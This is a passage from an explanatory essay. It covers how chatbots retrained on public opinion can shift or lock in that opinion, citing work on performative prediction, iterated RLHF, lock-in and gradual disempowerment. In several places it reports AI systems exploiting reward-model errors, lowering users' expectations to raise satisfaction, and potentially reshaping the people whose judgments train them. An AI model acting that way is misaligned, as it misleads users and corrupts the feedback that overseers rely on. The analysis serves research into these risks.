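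Carroll and colleagues point out that a reward model built from the judgments of many people at many times mixes all their evaluative states. It resembles privileged reward, except that nobody has chosen the privileged state and perhaps no actual person is in it. They expect such a mixture to encourage undesirable influence unless it happens to balance the combined preferences correctly.

They suggest that their model could be extended to the public by letting θ stand for a whole society's combined preferences. The inaction policy would then stand for a society without the system, which is the same comparison U(n) uses. Unambiguous desirability would be harder to meet if every individual had a veto. With 1,000 people who each have two possible selves, a policy would need the approval of all 2,000 selves. Collective Constitutional AI's rule is much weaker, since it requires only broad support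 in two groups, and only from people as they are when they vote.

A model that learns from its own judgments of which answers fit a written constitution gets no reward for pleasing the public, although it might learn to exploit weaknesses in how it judges. A fixed constitution has more in common with initial reward, because it gives the model no reason to change people so that they approve of its answers, but training still uses their original principles after they have changed their minds.

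Developers can bring back the incentive to change what users want without putting it into the training algorithm. Suppose a company releases two versions of a chatbot to different users and keeps whichever has the higher user satisfaction after six months. The first version raises satisfaction from 70 to 74 by giving better answers, while the second raises it from 70 to 76 by getting its users to expect less. The company keeps the second version, trains its successor from it, and repeats the test the following year. The company's choice rewards long-term influence on users, so neither version has to plan six months ahead.

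## Where does retraining on influenced opinion lead?

When a company retrains its chatbot every year on its users' opinions, the chatbot learns partly from its own earlier effects on them. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, after a framework that Perdomo and colleagues proposed in 2020. For example, a navigation app predicts that a side road will be clear, drivers follow its advice, and the road fills up. If engineers retrain the app on that traffic, it sends drivers somewhere else and the traffic changes again. The framework gives conditions under which this cycle stabilizes.

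### Stable and optimal models

Let m be a model and D(m) the data that people produce after developers release m. Let L(m, D) be the average loss of m on data D, which is low when m fits D well. In each round, developers find the model with the lowest loss on the latest data, release it and collect new data.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), which extends this work to language models, distinguishes two ways in which a model can be a good end point:

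- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on D(m), the data that m itself brings about. Retraining then produces the same model again.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if L(m, D(m)) is as low as possible. This compares each model on the data that it would itself bring about, so the data change with the model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

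ε < γ / β

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the theorem. Its three constants have the following meanings:

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data, a limit on how far they can move when the model changes by one unit.
- γ (gamma) measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the best model. If γ is large, the data point clearly to one model.
- β (beta) limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change by one unit. If β is large, a small change in the data can move the best model a long way.

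A one-unit change in the model therefore changes the data by at most ε units, which changes the next model by at most εβ/γ units. If εβ/γ is below 1, the changes shrink toward zero with repeated retraining. If it is above 1, they can grow, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) cites known examples where retraining never settles.

If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may still converge, but it isn't guaranteed to. Large neural networks generally don't have losses that curve upwards everywhere, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a chatbot's target will settle. It does show the importance of how strongly people respond to a change in the model.

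### A loop with an anchor

An invented example shows what convergence can hide. Let p be the share of the public that would support some principle without AI, say 60 per cent. The current model's position, x, is the level of support that it was trained to reflect. The strength of its pull, s, is a number between 0 and 1. Finally, b is a constant bias, a push in one direction that recurs in every round, such as a habit of mentioning risks before benefits. After people have used the model, their support is

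y = (1 − s)p + sx + b

Developers then retrain the model to match, so y becomes the new x. The process settles when the two are equal:

x = (1 − s)p + sx + b, which gives x = p + b/(1 − s)

Suppose b is 0.02, or 2 percentage points per round. If s is 0.5, support settles 4 points above p, at 64 per cent. If s is 0.9, it settles 20 points above p, at 80 per cent. The bias is the same in both cases, but when s is higher, each new model passes on more of the shift it learned from the last one. The shifts add up to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 points at s = 0.5, and to 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20 points at s = 0.9.

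If the loss is half the squared difference between the model's position and the public's, then γ and β are both 1 and ε is s, so by the theorem, retraining converges whenever s is below 1.

The target therefore converges, but it is not independent of AI. At s = 0.9, measured support would hold steady at 80 per cent, and the surveys would not show that it would have been 60 per cent without AI.

If b were zero, support would settle at p, no matter how strong the pull was or where the model started. In this example, the pull does lasting damage only by multiplying a bias. A developer who wanted an independent target would need to look for small, consistent biases, such as the shift towards liberal policies that Chen and colleagues' results suggest.

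### When the anchor moves

The loop settles because p never changes. In every round, people start again from what they would think without AI, and the model pulls them only part of the way from there. Suppose instead that they start from their latest opinion, q. The model already matches q, so its pull has no effect, and only the bias remains:

new q = (1 − s)q + sq + b = q + b

Opinion now moves by b in every round until it reaches the end of the scale. The table shows support after different numbers of rounds if it starts at 60 per cent and b is 0.02.

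| Round | Anchored to p, s = 0.5 | Anchored to p, s = 0.9 | Anchored to latest opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 64% | 68% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 73% | 80% |
| 20 | 64% | 78% | 100% |

After five rounds, the last two columns differ by 2 points, less than the margin of error in a survey of 1,000 people. A developer who retrained once a year could wait a long time to learn whether the target would settle.

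Retraining is part of the problem in the last column. If the developer left the model at 60 per cent, it would anchor opinion, which would settle at x + b/s, or 64 per cent for s = 0.5. When the developer keeps retraining the model to match the public, neither the model nor public opinion stays fixed.

The bias matters too. In the example near the beginning, the public started at 70, the model started at 40, and both ended at 55. People had no anchor there either, but there was no bias, and the loop settled. Where it settled depended on where the model started, so the target was still not independent of the model.

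Real people are probably somewhere in between. If their opinions return a fraction a of the way to p before each round, the final shift is b/(a(1 − s)). With b = 0.02, s = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the shift is 0.02/(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.2, five times as large as with a full return (a = 1).

In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than half of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o had faded after one month, so people do seem to move back towards their earlier views. But the participants lived among people who hadn't had the same conversation. If friends and newspapers brought them back, that pull would weaken as AI influenced the friends and newspapers too.

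*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) studies this kind of process in general. In its framework, the population's response depends on its current state as well as on the latest model, and the paper gives conditions under which retraining still reaches an equilibrium. It also examines cases where some groups get the information and resources to respond to a new model sooner than others. In a public consultation, a survey could then find some groups already adapted to the chatbot and others still close to p.

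RLHF penalises a language model for drifting too far from a reference model, the one it started from. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that in long-run training, developers periodically replace this reference model with a newer one and add preference data generated by current models. The paper analyses a simplified training method and proves that, for some kinds of preferences, comparing answers from the current model can make its successors more extreme and less varied.

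### Stable is not the same as best

A stable model need not be a good one, even by the developer's own measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some problems retraining reliably converges to the model with the highest possible loss on the data it brings about.

Another invented example shows how this can happen. A chatbot cites sources in a share m of its answers, and people's desire for sources is 0.75m, because people who rarely see sources don't miss them. The benefit of citing is that desire times m, and the drawback, longer and slower answers, is m²/2. Developers who treat the current desire as fixed maximize the benefit minus the drawback by setting m equal to that desire.

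If the chatbot starts by always citing sources, the appetite is 0.75, so retraining lowers m to 0.75. The appetite then falls to about 0.56, m follows, and both continue towards zero, where the chatbot never cites sources and the public doesn't want any. The net benefit falls from 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 to 0. Every other value of m gives a net benefit above 0, so retraining leads to the worst value.

Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning. In a small simulation from *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward for each of four actions equalled the probability that the policy would choose it. A policy that chose each action with equal probability received the same reward for all four, so retraining did not favour any other policy. An algorithm that accounted for the policy's effect on the rewards found better policies.

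A performatively optimal model does best on the data people produce after it has influenced them, so it can be optimal because it changed what they want. A developer who pursued performative optimality would keep the chatbot citing sources, which would keep the public's appetite for them alive. This may make optimality look like the better goal, but the numbers would be identical if the chatbot flattered people instead and they came to want flattery in the same way. Neither kind of end point has to match U(n), the target the public would have set without the system.

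### Two curators with fixed preferences

So far, developers have simply trained the model to fit the public's latest answers. In practice, a company has preferences of its own and selects what its models learn. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, model a loop in which the company, which they call the owner, and the public take turns:

1. The owner compares the available outputs and keeps the ones it prefers.
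2. It trains the next model on them.
3. People use this model and preserve some of its outputs, for example by sharing or upvoting them.
4. Those outputs join the data for the next round.

Both sides choose by a version of the Bradley–Terry rule for more than two options, so either can still pick an output it likes less. Over many rounds, however, small advantages become decisive. If the ratio of one kind of answer to another grows by 10 per cent each round, it will be about 117 times as large after 50 rounds (1.1^50).

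The long-run result depends on how far the two sides' favourite outputs overlap.

If they have the same favourites, all other outputs disappear exponentially fast. The favourites keep their original proportions relative to each other, so two that started with 30 and 10 per cent of the output would end with 75 and 25 per cent. Falahati and colleagues call this a consensus trap, because diversity disappears fastest when everyone agrees.

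If a company and the public share only some of their favourite kinds of answer, retraining eventually leaves only the shared ones. Suppose the company wants a health chatbot either to refer people to a doctor or to answer with sources, and the public wants either answers with sources or blunt answers without them. The chatbot will eventually give only answers with sources.

Because the owner selects first, if there is no overlap, its favourites survive and the public chooses among them. A company that wants only referrals will get them, and a public that wants direct answers can at most get the kind of referral it dislikes least, perhaps one with an explanation.

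Falahati and colleagues then prove an impossibility theorem. If the two sides have different sets of favourites, no mechanism of this kind can have all three of the following properties:

- Full coverage: outputs that only one side favours keep a share that doesn't shrink to nothing.
- Symmetric influence: exchanging the two sides' preferences wouldn't change the result.
- Independence from the starting distribution: any two starting models that can produce every kind of output lead to the same result.

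They conclude that designers must choose which property to give up, but their other theorems suggest the choice is narrower. In both cases where the sides disagree, outputs that only the public favours disappear, so coverage fails anyway. Accepting unequal influence, or a result that depends on the starting model, wouldn't restore coverage unless the designer also changed how the selection works.

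The third property is also different from a target being independent of AI's influence. It concerns which model the loop began with, so a loop could have it even if the system had changed everyone's mind along the way.

In the Alignment Game, however, both sides' preferences are fixed, and only the content changes. In the last example, the public still wants direct answers in the final round, but it no longer sees any. The record of what people shared and upvoted would still show them choosing referrals with explanations. A developer who took these choices as the public's wishes would be wrong, even though the chatbot had changed no one's preferences.

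The experiments support the theory only partly. In a simulation with points on a plane, the results matched all three cases after 100 rounds. In another experiment, Falahati and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write very short texts, with the owner and the public preferring different lengths. When the preferences didn't overlap, the texts settled at around 4 words. The paper gives the owner's preferred length as 3 to 4 words in one place and 1 to 3 in another, and the result fits the theorem only if the first range is correct.

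### Retraining the reward model

Repeated RLHF also creates a loop, because each new reward model learns from comparisons between answers that the latest language model wrote. Developers collect new comparisons to guard against over-optimisation, in which a language model learns to exploit errors in the reward model and its scores rise without any real gain in approval. The new comparisons should expose those errors.

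*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining, with a large reward model standing in for human judges. Over-optimisation tended to fall from round to round, although most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount remained at the end. The reward models worked best when they were trained on comparisons from all previous rounds instead of only the latest.

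*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how the same procedure can go wrong. A change in the language model affects its future scores by changing both the answers that the current reward model scores and the data that the next reward model learns from. Standard training ignores the effect on the next reward model. The language model may therefore concentrate on answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error. In the paper's small-scale tests, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Adding a penalty for the ignored effect prevented the collapse in simple simulations and in tests with a small language model.

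The two results are compatible, since Wolf and colleagues studied a case in which new data largely corrected the reward model's errors, and Gauthier and colleagues explain when new data may fail to do so. In both papers, people's preferences stay the same, so the reward model always has a correct answer to approach. If preferences could change too, a language model trained to anticipate the next reward model might also gain by changing the people whose judgments it learns from, as the system did with Bob.

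### When preferences move too

Falahati and colleagues name fixed preferences as a limitation and ask for models in which preferences and outputs change together. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide such a model in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, people pick their favourites from the current model's outputs, developers train the next model on these picks, and people's preferences then move a little towards the new model's outputs.

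If the training data consist only of such picks, any kind of output can end up taking over completely. A kind with a large enough lead at the start will do so, and people will end up preferring it. If developers mix in enough data from a fixed reference set, the loop reaches the same end point wherever it starts.

Wei and colleagues tested this with an image generator and ten kinds of pictures, such as aeroplanes, cats and frogs. They used a formula in place of people to simulate the public's preferences. When the simulated public initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes in the output rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When it initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate. When real photographs made up 90 per cent of each round's training data, all ten kinds kept roughly equal shares in both cases.

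Changing preferences contributed little to these results. The simulated preferences moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model's output in each round, so about 82 per cent of the original preference remained after 20 rounds (0.99^20). Aeroplanes came to dominate mainly because a nearly constant preference selected them repeatedly, much as in the Alignment Game. The pictures stayed varied in the runs with real photographs, but because preferences moved so little, those runs don't show that the two simulated publics had come to want the same things.

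The theorem's conditions are also far stricter than the experiment's. The theorem guarantees a single end point only if the share of AI-made data stays below a limit, which falls as people choose more decisively between outputs. Even if people chose almost at random, more than five-sixths of the data would have to come from the reference set. At the decisiveness used in the experiment, less than one part in ten billion could come from the AI. The experiment used 10 per cent and the shares stayed even, so the theorem doesn't show how much reference data a developer would need.

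The anchor makes the target converge to a single end point, but where that point lies matters more for alignment. At that point, people's preferences match the average of what the model produces, and the reference set and its share of the data determine that average. The loop ends there whatever people wanted at the beginning. Whoever chooses the reference set therefore also chooses, in the long run, what the public will want.

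Wei and colleagues present this as a way to steer the loop. In one test, they chose a reference set to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8 per cent or more of the output, although the simulated public initially wanted aeroplanes. All four were above 8 per cent after 20 rounds, even though two-thirds of the training data came from the AI. A company could use the same method to preserve minority languages or viewpoints, or to preserve the company's own viewpoints.

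## Could the feedback loop lock in present values?

A company could deliberately choose reference data to protect a viewpoint, but the feedback loop might also preserve the public's present views without anyone intending it. Lock-in means that present values or beliefs persist because the loop suppresses their revision. It is narrower than convergence, since people can also stop changing their minds because they have considered and rejected the alternatives.

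### Counting the same opinion twice

Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that closing the high street would hurt the shops. Thousands of other residents tell it similar things, and the developers train the next version on these conversations. When Ana asks the new version, it says the shops would probably suffer. She takes this as independent confirmation, although her own opinion was in the training data, and becomes more certain. The developers then treat her firmer opinion as new evidence of what people think.

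*The Lock-in Hypothesis* models this process mathematically. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity μ. In each round, each of the N agents takes a noisy measurement of μ and updates its private average. Each agent also forms a combined belief from that average and what it hears from others, giving more weight to sources that seem more confident. The AI hears from everyone, while people hear only from the AI.

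λ₁ and λ₂ are measures of how much the people and the AI trust each other. λ₁ is the share of each person's stated confidence that the AI accepts, and λ₂ is the share of the AI's confidence that each person accepts. At 1, the listener takes the confidence at face value, and at 0.1 counts a tenth of it. Neither side accounts for its own influence on the other.

Confidence therefore travels from the people to the AI and back, and each round trip multiplies it by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The threshold for lock-in is

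(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

With 101 agents and mutual trust of 0.09, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, so the echo fades and everyone's combined belief approaches the truth as measurements accumulate. With mutual trust of 0.11, the product is 1.21, so the echo grows by 21 per cent on each round trip and eventually overwhelms the measurements.

Above the threshold, the combined beliefs have zero probability of converging to the true value, μ. The paper states this theorem for the private averages, but those approach μ regardless of how much the agents trust one another, and the proof in the appendix is about the combined beliefs.

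In this theorem, any belief other than exactly μ is "false", so the size of the group's error matters. Working through the model's equations for mutual trust of 0.11 gives a final error that is typically about 3 per cent of the error in a single measurement. It is this small because the errors of 100 people largely cancel out, which shared errors would not do. But the group also becomes so confident that new measurements hardly count. The model doesn't allow the truth to change, but if it did change later, the group would fail to notice.

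The paper describes the condition for lock-in as relatively weak. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would be enough, although the paper notes that people trust a source less when it speaks for a larger group. Lock-in also depends heavily on whether the AI becomes more confident when more people agree. If the AI treated the whole public as no more informative than one person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

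### A hundred simulated people

The researchers also simulated the loop with language models. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority saw the group's opinions and gave its own, and the simulated people then updated theirs.

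Another model rated each opinion from 0 to 1, with opposite extremes at the two ends. On each of the four topics, opinions finished close together, near either 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions about Ginsburg began in two camps, averaging near 0.5, and ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

The instructions may explain part of this. They described the authority as having expertise, prohibited calling the issue complex, and required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. An agent that had settled on 0.5 would have struggled to report it. The agents also received no new evidence that could have changed their minds again. The simulation is therefore better evidence that opinions can converge than that they become extreme.

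### What ChatGPT users wrote about

The researchers looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a dataset of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models on a mirror site over about a year. From roughly 840,000 conversations, they discarded nearly 98,000 that looked like automated use. A language model then listed what the rest discussed, and software arranged 5.4 million of these concepts into a tree of broader and narrower categories.

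Their main measure of diversity depends on how broad a category must be to contain two randomly chosen concepts. If a tree has a million concepts and the smallest category that covers a typical pair has 1,000, diversity is 0.5. Diversity is 1 if only the whole tree covers the pair, and 0 if the two concepts are identical. The researchers focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

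Over the whole period, this kind of diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both changes were statistically significant. The paper suggests that diversity may sometimes rise because users discover more of what a chatbot can do.

The researchers then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. Most of the alternative measures did the same, but one turned upwards after an update to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a separate analysis of the most active 1 per cent of users, updates appeared to reduce each person's diversity on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

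Looking for sudden changes helps rule out slow causes, such as the gradual arrival of different users, but it can't rule out everything else that happened at about the same time. For example, a new version may be better at some tasks, so people use it more for those and less for others. Someone who starts using a chatbot mainly for essays on one religious text would mention fewer concepts without having changed any beliefs.

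Concepts are also an imperfect guide to opinions. People arguing for and against abortion mention many of the same concepts, so a fierce debate could get the same score as complete agreement. The results therefore show that people wrote about a narrower range of concepts, which may or may not mean that their opinions narrowed too.

Even if the updates did narrow people's views, they could have done so without a feedback loop, because a newer model may influence people more strongly than the old one, whatever its developers trained it on. Testing for a loop would require comparing a model trained on users whom AI had influenced with an otherwise identical one trained on people whom it had not. The researchers describe their evidence as early and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. They think AI companies are well placed to run randomised experiments.

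### Assistants that lag behind their users

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model a different route to lock-in. Each person has a personal assistant that learns her values, while circumstances change and make different values suitable. At each step:

- The assistant's picture of the user, M, moves a fraction λ of the way towards her actual values, V.
- Her values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture of her.
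- Her values also move a fraction w of the way towards E, the values that would serve her best in present circumstances.

The full model adds random exploration and the influence of friends. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but in the equations it is the assistant's influence on the user. The paper assumes that an assistant that sticks closely to its picture of a user will earn her trust and so influence her more. The results therefore show what happens when a user moves towards an assistant's outdated picture of her, not that an assistant that serves its user well must hold her back.

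If the best values change at a steady pace, the user ends up a constant distance behind them. Measured in steps of that change, her lag is

(α + λ) / (λw)

With w = 0.05, the formula gives these lags:

| Influence on the user (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | User's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 steps |

The assistant's influence increases the user's lag from 20 steps to 40, but faster learning removes most of the increase. An assistant that learns faster has a more recent estimate of her preferences, so it pulls her toward less outdated ones.

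User satisfaction might not reveal the difference between the first two rows. In both, the gap between a user's values and her assistant's picture of them is 1/λ, or 10 steps. People in the model decide how much to use the assistant by how well it matches their values, so they would use it equally in both cases. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which user and assistant agree with each other while both fall behind.

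They also simulated a sudden change of circumstances. Over the next 120 steps, a population with α = 0.1 largely recovered, but one with α = 0.5 appeared trapped. With the paper's default settings, the equations imply that about 6 per cent of the original gap would remain in the first population by then, and about 37 per cent in the second. The second gap would keep shrinking, though, and reach 6 per cent after roughly 350 steps. This kind of lock-in is therefore long but temporary, as long as the assistant keeps learning and circumstances stop changing.

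If the assistant never updates its picture of the user, λ is 0 and the delay becomes permanent. With α = 0.1 and w = 0.05, her values settle only a third of the way from the old optimum to the new one (0.05 / 0.15). If circumstances keep changing, her values move at a third of the optimum's pace, and the gap between them grows without limit. Similarly, a chatbot trained once on a public survey and never updated could slow the changes in people's views that a later survey should measure.

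Institutions can extend the delay because they partly follow public opinion. In a version of the model where circumstances also move towards people's average values, users whose values change slowly slow down the whole society. If this pull is as strong as individual learning (0.05), society changes at half its natural pace when assistants have no influence and at a third when α and λ are both 0.1.

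All these results assume that E is worth following. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that circumstances can also reward harmful values, for example during an erosion of human rights. An assistant that kept people close to their earlier values would then protect them, but this would count as a loss in the model.

### Different kinds of lock-in

In the model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, people fail to reach a fixed truth. That suits a question such as whether the shops will lose trade, but Ana couldn't find out by measurement how much quiet should matter to her. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people instead fail to reach an optimal set of values that changes over time. This lets the researchers study values directly, but they have to assume that some values are optimal, which people often dispute.

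Neither paper models a constitution that the public writes and periodically revises. The first models a single AI that pools everyone's beliefs, which resembles aggregation, but includes no vote or written principles. The second gives everyone a separate assistant. In an appendix, Tomašev and colleagues add a constitution, but the developer writes it and never changes it.

That extension still shows how a public constitution might make people's views more alike. Suppose two groups of equal size live in different circumstances that suit opposite values, +1 and −1, and a neutral constitution sits at 0. If k is the strength of the constitution's pull on the assistants, the first group's values settle at

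w / (w + c), where c = αk / (λ + k)

With w = 0.05 and α, λ and k all equal to 0.1, c is 0.05. The first group settles at 0.5 and the second at −0.5, so the difference between them halves even if they never speak to each other.

A constitution that perfectly represented the average of the two groups would also sit at 0, so it would have the same effect. As in the earlier coin-toss example, a target based on average opinion would not show that AI had changed everyone's views.

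The feedback loop would also affect other ways of aggregating opinions. In Collective Constitutional AI, a statement with 96 per cent support in one group and 75 per cent in the other would score 0.720, just below the cut-off of 0.723. If the gap between the groups halved while their average stayed the same, support would be 90.75 and 80.25 per cent, and the score would rise to 0.728. The statement would then enter the constitution as a consensus that the assistants had helped to create.

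Real language models seem to offer people less variety than they want. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied substantially more than the models' answers. It is harder to establish whether such models also make people's preferences less varied. The closest precedent is research on recommendation systems, and according to *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion about whether those systems create echo chambers.

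Recommendation systems choose content for each user, whereas developers mostly train language models on everyone's preferences together. Recommendation systems may divide people by showing them different things, while a shared chatbot is more likely to draw everyone towards the same views. Giving everyone a personalised chatbot would avoid this, but it could leave each person hearing only their own views repeated back.

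### Culture that no longer depends on people

Both models assume that people's values eventually follow either the truth or their own interests, unless AI interferes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what has kept culture at least roughly aligned with human interests, and whether AI could remove it.

On one view, ideas, customs and values are variants that compete to spread, much as genes do. Some spread because they help people, like recipes or ways of settling disputes, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. But all have needed people to carry them. A custom that badly harmed its community tended to disappear when the community failed, which limited how harmful a lasting culture could be.

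AI systems can now create and pass on culture, and they may increasingly be its audience. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas could succeed because machines easily understand and reproduce them, even if they are bad for people. Their early example is Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users shared their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data. Later models from other companies behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but public writing had spread a pattern that nobody designed from one company's model to others.

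Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to change faster, leaving people less time to learn to resist harmful ideas, which at first is almost the opposite of lock-in. But people's loss of influence over the direction of change could become permanent. A developer might still consult the public every year and get different answers each time, but the ideas behind those changes would increasingly come from machines.

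*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a published reply, accepts the central point about culture. It says the old constraint kept people economically productive and therefore alive, and agrees that the constraint would no longer apply once AI made human labour obsolete. Chatbots already influence what people read and write, but societies still depend on human work, so a culture that ruined people's ability to work would still run into trouble.

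Even without that constraint, people could try to protect their influence in other ways. Kulveit and colleagues mention guiding culture deliberately through education, criticism and content moderation, and governments can regulate companies. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, which defends their argument, grants that each of these responses is reasonable by itself. It objects that people who study one system tend to rely on another to correct it, although a declining need for humans would weaken all of them at once. The objection is strongest if AI replaces people in government, the economy and culture at about the same time. If AI replaced them unevenly, people could keep some power over the rest through the systems that still needed them.

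### What could break the loop

Experience is the most basic force against lock-in. If Ana's street closes and the shops do well, she can see this without asking a chatbot. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* also lists fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions, but it doesn't determine how these forces interact with the loop. The forces should work best on factual questions with visible answers. Experience corrects beliefs about the distant future more slowly, and it may never settle how much quiet is worth compared with trade.

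Even this protection weakens if people learn about events mainly through their assistants. In another extension by Tomašev and colleagues, a share φ of what the user learns about her circumstances instead reflects the assistant's picture of her. If φ is 0.5, her own learning falls from 0.05 to 0.025 and the assistant's influence rises from 0.1 to 0.125. With λ = 0.1, her lag grows from 40 steps to 90.

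Chatbots can also dislodge entrenched beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Unlike a sycophantic chatbot, the AI in that experiment had a purpose of its own and did not simply reflect its users' views.

How well competition between companies prevents lock-in depends on whose views each model learns. In the earlier example of 100 people and mutual trust of 0.11, if half the people use one company's model and half use another's, and each model learns only from its own users, the product in each loop is 50 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.605, which is below the threshold. If everyone uses both models and trusts each as much as they trusted the single model, and both models learn from everyone, the product is 2 × 1.21 = 2.42, and lock-in becomes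 more likely. If people instead divide their trust between the two models, the product stays at 1.21.

Competing models may also learn from one another. Tomašev and colleagues simulated two people who had no contact but whose assistants trained on each other's output. When the assistants learned more strongly from each other than from their users, they became more like each other than like their users. A person who compared the two for a second opinion would then be wrong to treat their agreement as independent evidence.

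The longest-term force is generational change. Young people grow up in different circumstances and often reach different conclusions from their parents, so a society can change its values even if few adults change theirs. Neither model includes generational change. Tomašev and colleagues keep the same population throughout and say their results apply only within a generation.

New generations would weaken lock-in if they formed their views before AI had much influence on them, or if they distrusted assistants that repeated their parents' views. But children who use chatbots from an early age don't form their views independently of AI. If developers train those chatbots mainly on adults' preferences, the chatbots could pass the older generation's values on to children who might otherwise have developed different ones.

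## Does deliberation give AI a firmer target?

Experience and competing sources can correct people's opinions after a developer has recorded them. A developer could also try to improve the opinions first through deliberation, in which people form or revise their views by exchanging reasons with others before a decision. The developer would give them information and time to discuss it.

There are good reasons to expect better answers from deliberation. Someone who would otherwise answer at random may form an opinion. Ana may learn before she votes, rather than afterwards, that shops in similar towns kept their customers. A chatbot may also find it harder to change an opinion that someone has kept after hearing a few objections, although this has not been established.

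Deliberation has already helped to set the target of one algorithm. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the rules were based on how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would add. Critics asked whether this was fair to older people and whether it ignored medical urgency. After many rounds of consultation with experts, patients and advocates, the country adopted an algorithm that weighs ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. The process took 20 years, which is far too slow for a company that retrains its chatbot every year.

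### Polls with a discussion in the middle

A deliberative poll, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, is much faster. Organisers survey a representative sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue, and then ask for their views again. Moderators make sure everyone gets to speak but don't try to produce agreement. The second survey estimates what the public would think if everyone had the same opportunity to learn and discuss.

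Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to achieve three things at once: counting everyone equally, including as many people as possible, and having them think carefully. A deliberative poll gives up wide participation, so people who don't take part keep the opinions they already had. A chatbot trained on the participants' final answers might therefore seem wrong to many of its users. If the developer used an ordinary survey the following year, the target could move back toward the wider public's opinions even if nobody had changed their mind.

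### How discussion can make votes add up

Deliberation could also make opinions easier to combine. Suppose Ana and two other residents, Ben and Cara, rank three options for the high street: closing it to cars permanently, closing it only at weekends, and keeping it open. The first column of the table gives their initial rankings, from best to worst.

| | Before discussion | If they agree the issue is traffic | If they agree the issue is council control |
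|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | close, weekends, open | close, weekends, open | close, weekends, open |
| Ben | weekends, open, close | weekends, open, close | weekends, close, open |
| Cara | open, close, weekends | open, weekends, close | open, close, weekends |
| Majority winner | none | weekends | close |

Before the discussion, two of the three residents prefer permanent closure to weekend closure, two prefer weekend closure to an open street, and two prefer an open street to permanent closure. This is a majority cycle, in which every option loses to another. If the council votes first between permanent and weekend closure, then between the winner and an open street, the street stays open. Starting with a different pair gives a different result, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome. A reward model trained on the three residents' choices would give all three options the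 same score.

Suppose they then agree that the main issue is how much traffic to allow. Weekend closure lies between the other two options, so Cara, who wants the most traffic, now ranks it second. Everyone's ranking is now single-peaked, meaning each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Weekend closure beats both alternatives, although nobody has changed their first choice. With an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences along a shared dimension always produce a majority winner, which is the middle voter's favourite.

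List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) tested this idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* with data from deliberative polls. Participants' rankings came closer to being single-peaked after deliberation. The change was larger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase, so people mostly came to share a view of what they disagreed about. These results are encouraging for questions about how chatbots should behave, since most people have given those questions little thought.

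But people could agree on different dimensions, and which one they agree on can change the result. In the last column of the table, the residents agree that the issue is how actively the council should manage the street. Leaving it open takes the least management, closing it permanently takes more because it has to be done once, and putting up barriers every weekend takes the most. Ben wants the most active council, so he now ranks permanent closure second, and it wins even though everyone's first choice is the same as before. If a chatbot or a briefing document supplies the dimension, deliberation could give developers a coherent target that still depends on who framed the discussion.

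### The Habermas Machine

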